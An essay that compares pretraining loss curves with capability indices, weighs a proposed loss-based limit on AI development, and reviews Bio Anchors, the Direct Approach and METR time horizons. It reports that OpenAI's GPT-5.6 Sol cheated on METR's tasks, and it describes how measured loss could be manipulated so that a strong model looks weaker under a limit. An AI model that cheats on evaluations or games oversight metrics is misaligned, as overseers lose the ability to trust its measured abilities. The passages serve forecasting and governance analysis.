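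Over the longer stretch, from 0.91 to 0.76, the same exponent implies 42 times GPT-4's compute. Multiplying the outside estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 operations, by 42 gives 8 × 10^26, a little less than the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. By this calculation, OpenAI fell behind the old curve and then returned to it, much as gw suggests. But the agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the exponent was fitted to web text with no floor, and better data and model designs should have put OpenAI ahead of the old curve.

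### Different abilities at the same loss

To compare loss with ability, one needs a measure of ability that covers many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines benchmark scores using a type of model that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics, in which the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

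$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Fitting all the results together puts every model's ability on one scale, so even models that were never given the same test can be compared. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A rise from 130 to 140 may not represent as much progress as one from 140 to 150.

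Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. Kaplan compares it with the losses of several models, in figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, puts into a table:

| Model | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
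| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a gap slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3's base model but scores 12 points lower than o3. Ranking OpenAI's early 2025 models by loss would therefore not have put the strongest one first.

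The base model's loss can't reflect these gains because OpenAI and Anthropic measure it before the training that produces them. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose a base model takes a sound approach to a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts, because the text it learned from contains many poor approaches. Reinforcement learning might raise this to 80%. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the surrounding software and tools) lets it apply what it knows.

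Longer reasoning at the time of use helps in a different way. When a company measures loss, the model has a single pass through its network to assign probabilities to each next token. When the model works on a problem, it can write ten thousand tokens before answering, and each token adds another pass that builds on the earlier ones. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, it gets through a hundred steps without error 37% of the time. If it also learns to correct nine in ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes rises to about 90%, even though it predicts ordinary text no better than before.

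Repeated attempts have a similar effect wherever something can check the answers. With a success rate of $p$ and $n$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

so a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Mathematics and programming benefit most, because a proof checker or a set of tests can pick out the attempt that worked.

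It is hard to say how much of o3's lead over GPT-4o comes from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, companies expanded reinforcement learning, began training models to write out their reasoning, and used more computation on each answer.

Ivanov tried to separate the part of progress that comes with lower loss from the rest. The data were 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their base models' losses on text published after all of them had finished training, and fitted

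$$\text{ECI} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{loss} + \beta_2 \times \text{release date}$$

which explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so roughly half of their progress came without any improvement in prediction. The release date stands in for everything else that changed over those 18 months, though. It would include better post-training and longer reasoning, but also any tendency of developers to train for the benchmarks in the index.

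### Ability and loss on different schedules

If loss drove most progress in ability, the two curves should bend at about the same time. They didn't.

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. Progress had clearly sped up on three of them: METR's time horizon, which is based on how long people need for the tasks an AI can do, ECI, and an index of mathematics. Two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, in the middle of OpenAI's plateau. Epoch AI also found dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on the tests people cared about in each period. Most of the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came while the loss barely changed.

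The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, and adds that the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other areas may have been slower.

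The connection with reinforcement learning looks stronger when each company is considered separately. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist observes that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's ECI scores show no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Many people attributed this later break to coding agents speeding up AI development, but nobody had explained OpenAI's break that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. The data are too sparse and noisy to settle the question, but a shared cause is the simpler explanation.

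Then in February 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but ECI stayed on its existing trend, which is strange given a rough calculation from two non-reasoning models. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 nats and the AECI score rose by 10 points. At that ratio, a loss falling by 0.022 nats a year would add 8 points a year, and one falling by 0.156 would add 56. Epoch AI estimates the actual frontier trend at 16.6 points a year. The ratio probably overstates the effect of pretraining, since GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and will also have had better post-training, but even a quarter of that ratio would have produced a visible bend in the ECI trend.

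In a METR research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and a colleague propose that models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary, reports that this might explain why OpenAI's loss data break their trend while ECI and another capability index, MCI, do not. METR calls the idea a hypothesis, and the note had less review than METR's usual research.

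The history would fit a simple version of this explanation. From 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI's models became much better at turning long outputs into correct answers, while their base models hardly improved. If the base models then improved quickly just as the gains from longer outputs slowed, overall capability could have kept rising at much the same rate. Comparing old and new models at several fixed output lengths would test this by showing whether the newer ones gain less from each increase. Alternatively, ECI may be slow to reflect improvements because its benchmarks contain too few questions hard enough to distinguish the newest models.

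### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Pachocki published the post to propose that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

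Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's example from Anthropic is the three Claude Sonnet models, and a limit set at their loss would have allowed all three. Ivanov's result suggests that a freeze on loss would cut the speed of progress to about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) if the open-weight trend carried over to the leading companies. The cut could be smaller if companies put all their effort into methods the limit didn't cover.

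A developer can also change the measured loss through the mix of training data or the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Ivanov notes that such a model would have an infinite loss, because the loss on a token given zero probability is infinite. More subtly, a developer could train a model to give a probability of one in a million to some harmless symbol that makes up 1% of the tokens in the test. Each occurrence would have a loss of 13.8 nats, and together they would raise the average by about 0.14. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then measure 0.90 and appear to be at GPT-4's level.

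Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could make the resulting systems more dangerous than better-pretrained ones. Lorica draws a related problem from the same article, which is that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train and then advance faster once the limit rose.

These objections apply to using loss alone, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining, is hard to compare across companies, is not tied to tests that people can act on, and has an unknown floor. Larsen and colleagues concluded that a simple freeze on loss would be good but other proposals would be better. Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

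### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's chart runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The lower loss came with greater ability, as one would expect from Pachocki's theory, but a single model can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

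According to the same Chinese report, Sam McCandlish, another co-author of the January 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's compute and about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's. Someone who knew only these models' compute and applied the 2020 curve would have badly underestimated them.

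Kaplan warns against comparing Anthropic's loss curve with OpenAI's to see which company is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own code, and says that only the slopes are comparable. The companies also use different tokenizers.

Even the rate at which loss falls each year depends partly on the code used for the test. If half the tokens in a company's codebase were boilerplate that every model predicted perfectly, each model's loss on the whole codebase would be half its loss on the rest of the code, and the loss would fall half as fast. A ratio between the rates in two periods on the same test, such as METR's factor of seven, doesn't have this problem, because the boilerplate halves both rates.

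The obvious remedy is to test all the models on the same text. Ivanov did this, adjusting the losses for the tokenizer, and found that the models' rankings hardly depended on whether the text was code, web pages or a miscellaneous mix. This also counts against another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's curve looks steep because recent models train on more code. Ivanov could run the models because their developers had released the weights, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can run the base models plotted on the two published curves.

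## From test scores to useful work and a date

Even if forecasters knew which tests a model would pass at each loss, they couldn't tell from that alone when models would do useful work. The date also depends on how much more training a model needs to do a job than to pass a test, and on how quickly developers can get that much compute. Forecasters couldn't learn either from loss measurements, so they had to make assumptions, some of which could move the date by decades.

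### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt of 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) announced a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to pass the charts around. The draft ran to more than 200 pages. Epoch AI judged in a later summary that it had probably still had a major influence on AI safety researchers.

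The report became known as Bio Anchors because it starts from biology. Cotra estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second, added a factor of ten in case artificial networks are less efficient, and converted the result into a number of parameters. Scaling laws then gave the number of training samples for a network of that size. The compute for training is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times S(N) \times H$$

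where $N$ is the number of parameters, $S(N)$ is the number of samples, and $H$ is the length of one sample in tokens. Cotra called $H$ the effective horizon length. It is the amount of data a developer needs to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse at the task.

For predicting text, $H$ is one token, because every token shows whether the change helped. Other tasks give slower feedback. A manager who changes how a team plans its projects may wait months to find out whether the change was an improvement, and a network learning the same skill by trial and error might have to work through months of experience for each sample. According to *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a person takes about a quarter of a second to process a token, while a task such as learning how to learn might need several days of data per sample, which Finnveden put at about 100,000 times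 longer. (The conversion is loose, since 100,000 quarter-seconds is seven hours.)

Cotra's model assumes that a network needs longer training for long-horizon tasks than for short-horizon ones, but about the same number of parameters. Finnveden could therefore use the GPT-3 benchmark curves as a clue to that number. The curves reached near-optimal scores close to Cotra's median number of parameters, which Finnveden took as some evidence for that median. This evidence was weak because Cotra's 80% interval ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters. Finnveden also doubted whether horizon length was a coherent quantity.

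### The same curve with different dates

Suppose two forecasters in 2020 accept the same loss curve and agree on when a model will match people at tasks with a horizon of one token. The first thinks this is enough to transform the economy. The second thinks the important jobs have a horizon 100,000 times longer, so training would need five more orders of magnitude of compute.

How many years that adds depends on where the compute comes from. If the largest training runs keep doubling every 3.4 months, a factor of 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, or 4.7 years. If spending stays flat and developers wait for cheaper hardware, prices must fall tenfold five times. Cotra's best guess was that each tenfold fall would take eight to nine years, for a total of 40 to 45 years.

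The table gives the extra years for several horizons, at four tokens a second. The middle column uses the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured after 2020, and the last uses a tenfold fall in prices every 8.5 years.

| Horizon | Extra compute | Doubling every 3.4 months | Growing 5 times a year | Cheaper hardware only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 times | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 5 years |
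| 1 hour | 14,400 times | 3.9 years | 5.9 years | 35 years |
| 7 hours | 100,000 times | 4.7 years | 7.2 years | 43 years |
| 1 week | 2.4 million times | 6.0 years | 9.1 years | 54 years |
| 1 year | 126 million times | 7.6 years | 11.6 years | 69 years |

Every cell is compatible with the same loss curve. GPT-3's loss would have been about 1.73 nats whichever row and column turned out to be right, so more precise measurements of loss wouldn't have helped anyone choose among the cells.

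Neither extreme was a realistic forecast. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, so a run 100,000 times larger would have cost $500 billion at 2020 prices. The 3.4-month doubling therefore could not have continued for long without falling prices or a huge increase in spending. No one expected spending to stay flat either, and Cotra's model combined growing budgets, cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

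### How Cotra's dates changed

Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years and other anchors, including all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. A weighted average of these put the likely date in the 2050s. By 2022 Cotra's own estimate had moved to about 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

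The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that the dates were too late mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Cotra's main source was the study of image classifiers that Branwen's 16-month halving time came from. Cotra suspected that progress would be slower on a transformative system than on a narrow benchmark, and so lowered the rate to about 30% a year, which halves the compute needed every 32 months. Cotra also wrote that this part of the model had received the least thought.

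Epoch AI later estimated that algorithmic progress was about threefold a year. Combined with growth in physical compute, this made effective compute grow by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives an earlier date, 2030. The threefold estimate is uncertain, since Patel and Han's small experiments imply less than twofold, but even that is well above Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress.

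The retrospective treats horizon length as less important, because the model had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude in total. Using only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result. Faster growth also means that an error in the horizon shifts the forecast date by less. Growth of 3.6 times a year covers a factor of 100,000 in nine years, while growth of 10.7 times a year covers it in less than five.

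The retrospective also concludes that we can rule out the shortest horizon, because today's models can already do tasks that take people hours but have not yet transformed the economy. But effective horizon length is how much data a developer needs to judge a change during training, which is different from how long a task the trained model can do.

Recent models seem to have needed less compute than the full multiplier implies. A working week is about 576,000 tokens at Cotra's rate, so a run like GPT-3's with week-long samples would take about 1.8 × 10^29 operations. GPT-6 Astra used less than a hundredth of that and can reportedly complete some tasks that take people a week, probably because much of what a model learns from single tokens and shorter tasks carries over to longer ones. These tasks are mostly programming, where feedback is quick, so the same may not be true of other kinds of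 work.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, a method for inferring a model's ability from its loss without assuming anything about brains or horizons. It estimates how much text a model can write before a judge can tell that the author isn't human. They argued that if nobody can distinguish a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can do the paper-writing part of a scientist's job.

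Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains the mathematics. The judge reads one token at a time and asks how much more likely it is from one author than from the other. If three tokens in a row favour the same author by factors of two, three and two, the odds are 12 to 1. When a person wrote the text, the logarithm of these odds moves towards the right answer by an average of $L - E$ per token, where $L$ is the model's loss and $E$ is the entropy of the text. An ideal judge who wants odds of ten to one therefore needs about

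$$n \approx \frac{\ln 10}{L - E}$$

tokens. A model 0.038 nats above the entropy could write about 60 tokens before the judge reached those odds. Halving the gap doubles the number of tokens. The formula gives an average, and in any one test the odds wander up and down before they settle.

Liu uses Chinchilla's scaling law to convert this into an estimate of compute, with the approximation $L - E = 1070 / C^{0.154}$, where $C$ is compute in operations. For GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, the gap $L - E$ is 0.14 nats and an ideal judge needs about 16 tokens. Reducing the gap to 0.038 nats takes about 8 × 10^28 operations, about 80 times as many as GPT-6 Astra used.

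Real judges are slower because they don't know the exact probabilities. The method represents this with a slowdown factor $s$, so that a person needs $s$ times as many tokens as the ideal judge. For a model to pass as human over $k$ tokens, the compute is then

$$C \approx \left(\frac{1070\,k}{s \ln 10}\right)^{6.5}$$

The exponent makes the result extremely sensitive to $s$. Epoch AI took the range for $s$ in its interactive version from an internal poll. The table applies those values to a paper of 10,000 tokens, about 7,000 words.

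| Judge | Slowdown factor | Compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 2 × 10^43 |
| Poll, 15th percentile | 9.84 | 7 × 10^36 |
| Poll, median | 53.1 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Poll, 85th percentile | 290 | 2 × 10^27 |

The compute in the last row is only twice that of GPT-6 Astra, while the compute in the second row is billions of times greater. Liu roughly measured the factor using an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether they were talking to a bot. They guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time after 30 to 50 tokens, which suggests a factor between 5 and 14. Even across that narrower range, the highest compute estimate is about 800 times the lowest, and the game used several models whose losses nobody had published.

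Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of world GDP, and concluded that the first AI to match people would almost certainly be something else. That fits how Barnett and Besiroglu presented the method, as an upper bound on the compute required. A model that can pass for a scientist can presumably do a scientist's work, but a model might also get correct results while writing prose that readers could recognise as a machine's within a paragraph.

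Critics raised other objections. The entropy $E$ comes from a fitted constant, and the two fits of Chinchilla's constant differ by 0.13 nats, more than three times the gap of 0.038. The curve also describes a general mixture of text, and the loss on scientific papers may fall at a different rate. Finally, an important paper goes beyond earlier papers, so imitating the existing literature may not be enough to produce one. A defender of the method replied to this last objection that the method is meant to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches of text, and that models already wrote poems unlike anything in their training data.

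The method relies on people's skill at telling two authors apart, not at predicting tokens, so the common objection that people predict tokens poorly doesn't apply. The slowdown factor causes a deeper problem. A high value lowers the estimated compute because the judge overlooks more of the differences, possibly including a mistake in the central proof. A paper that fools a careless reader isn't evidence that the model can do science, so the lowest compute estimates come with the weakest guarantee that it can.

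### Reliability, price and deployment

Even a model that performs well on realistic tasks may cost too much to be worth using. Finnveden's 2020 essay put GPT-3's price at one cent for 250 tokens, or about 180 words. If the price rises in proportion to a model's size, a model about 180 times larger would cost one cent per word. Finnveden compared this to paying $10 an hour to somebody who reads or writes 15 words a minute. Freelance writers charged between 3 and 30 cents a word, so one cent would be cheap for good writing, but too expensive for many small, menial jobs if the model did them worse than a person.

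When compute gets cheaper, the cost per word of running a model falls by less than the price of compute, because developers also train larger models. In Finnveden's calculation, training compute grows as model size to the power 1.74, while the cost per word grows in proportion to size. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and developers use ten times more of it for training, the model is 3.8 times larger and the cost per word falls by a factor of 2.7.

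Finnveden thought companies could still take years to adopt a model with near-optimal benchmark scores, even for the routine office tasks it could handle. Models could already have done some of those tasks in 2020, with enough spending on engineering. Finnveden also expected better software and hardware to cut the cost of training the near-optimal model to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years, which a large technology company could afford. The essay therefore suggested that such a model would become affordable between 2025 and 2030, but it gave no date for the model's effect on the economy.

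Somebody also has to find the mistakes, as with the propaganda bot that Brown and colleagues imagined. A model that does a task correctly 80% of the time saves time if a person can check each result in a quarter of the time the task takes, but not if checking takes as long as doing the task. Checking is hardest for work such as a research plan, which may take months to prove wrong.

Companies now pay far more for AI work than 2020 prices would suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of agent compute a day. The same agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run the models. This spending suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable despite their unreliability, at least for its own researchers.

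### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR's time horizon avoids the chain from loss to ability by testing models on the tasks themselves. The organisation introduced it in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time an expert needs for a task is a good predictor of whether a model will succeed. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and then has each model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of the form

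$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% time horizon is $h$, the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with one of the researchers, the easiest task is picking the file most likely to contain a password, which takes a few seconds. A mid-level task is writing a short script to process a table of data. One of the hardest is repairing a neural network with scrambled internal tables, which takes an engineer about eight hours. Rein says the aim was to explain how models could solve Olympiad mathematics but still fail at simple errands. Working time is a closer measure of whether a model can finish a long job than the rarity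 of the skill required.

On METR's scale, GPT-3 had a horizon of nine seconds and GPT-4 about four minutes. In the first published trend, the horizon doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the results with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Some forecasters had expected growth to return to the seven-month rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute, but there is no sign of that yet.

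Calculating a date from the time horizon makes the result much less sensitive to assumptions. Suppose AI needs to handle tasks that take a working year, 50 times longer than a working week. That requires 5.6 more doublings, which would take about 20 months at the current rate or a little over three years at the old one. If tasks that take a working month are enough, it would take roughly seven months at the current rate or fourteen at the old one. These differences are small compared with the decades in the table of horizons above, provided that the trend continues and the tasks resemble real work.

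Both conditions are open to question, and the measurements have become harder to make. METR (2026) noted in January that its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

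Equal multiples don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for them. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, so some of that year's apparent acceleration may come from the tasks rather than the models.

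Time horizons also depend on the success rate chosen. METR's early estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%. Extending the same fitted curve to 99% gives about nine seconds. That figure is unreliable because it is so far from the data, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Still, the calculation shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time.

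Even Cotra, who now works at METR, has found the trend hard to predict. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at around 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The reported working week falls between the two forecasts. Cotra also questions whether the measure still makes sense for very long tasks. A one-hour bug is hard to divide among several people, but a project of several months usually consists of smaller pieces. If agents can manage the pieces and keep good records, a horizon of 80 hours might be enough for projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

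METR says that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly in software, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and the people timed on them were new to the material, like a contractor on the first day. Models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when a person judges the whole result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in the November update, models tried to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capability index.

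Naam (2026) estimates the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times those that OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times those at Google. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from capability scores instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the ratios are rough. If the factor of 33 stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current rate. Naam argues that the factor is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

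There is also evidence that the trend could speed up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how far coding agents are speeding up the company's research, and a METR study found that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That conclusion depends on whether faster research keeps producing better researchers, and a large part of research is judgement, on which the models did worst in METR's tests.

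### What the loss data could not decide

One can write the 2020 forecasts as a single formula. Let $L^*$ be the loss that the relevant abilities require, $C(L^*)$ the compute at which the curve reaches it, and $C_0$ GPT-3's compute. Let $H$ be the horizon multiplier, $g$ the yearly growth rate of effective compute, and $d$ the delay before people put the system to use. The date is

$$T = 2020 + \frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(\frac{C(L^*)\,H}{C_0}\right) + d$$

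Loss measurements determine only the function $C$ in the formula. Branwen's dates of 2027 and 2038, for example, come from the same curve and the same $L^*$ but different assumptions about growth and spending.

Different assumptions about the required loss and horizon length can also lead to nearly the same date. On the GPT-3 curve, a loss of 1.0 nats takes about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute. So a forecaster who thinks that transformative AI requires a loss of 1.0 with a one-token horizon gets almost the same date as one who thinks that GPT-3's own loss is low enough but the horizon is 100,000 times longer. Both would predict the same loss for every training run in between, so no number of loss measurements can change the odds between their views.

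Some people answered that GPT-3 still justified shorter timelines. Before 2020, a reasonable person could suspect that making language models larger would soon stop improving them. The trend could have failed with GPT-3, but it continued. Finnveden thought that such a steady trend was less likely to stop suddenly. GPT-3 also came with benchmark scores, which are evidence about how much capability a lower loss brings, and it showed that at least one company would pay for a much larger run.

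This reply is correct, but it supports only a limited change in the forecast. Suppose that in early 2020 someone gave even odds that scaling would keep producing gains. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 30% if it did and 5% if it didn't, so their overall forecast was 17.5%. If GPT-3 raised their odds for scaling to 70%, their forecast should have risen to 22.5%. Even certainty about scaling could have raised it only to 30%. That 30% depends on beliefs about the required loss, the horizon, growth and deployment. If they had changed it to 60%, perhaps after deciding that long horizons don't matter, their forecast would have gone from 22.5% to 43.5% without any new loss data.

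How much GPT-3 should have changed a forecaster's views therefore depended on what they believed before. Someone who had expected scaling to fail had good reason to change their forecast a lot, but someone who already expected the smaller models' trends to continue had much less reason to, because, as Finnveden found, GPT-3's benchmark performance neither broke nor accelerated the trend.
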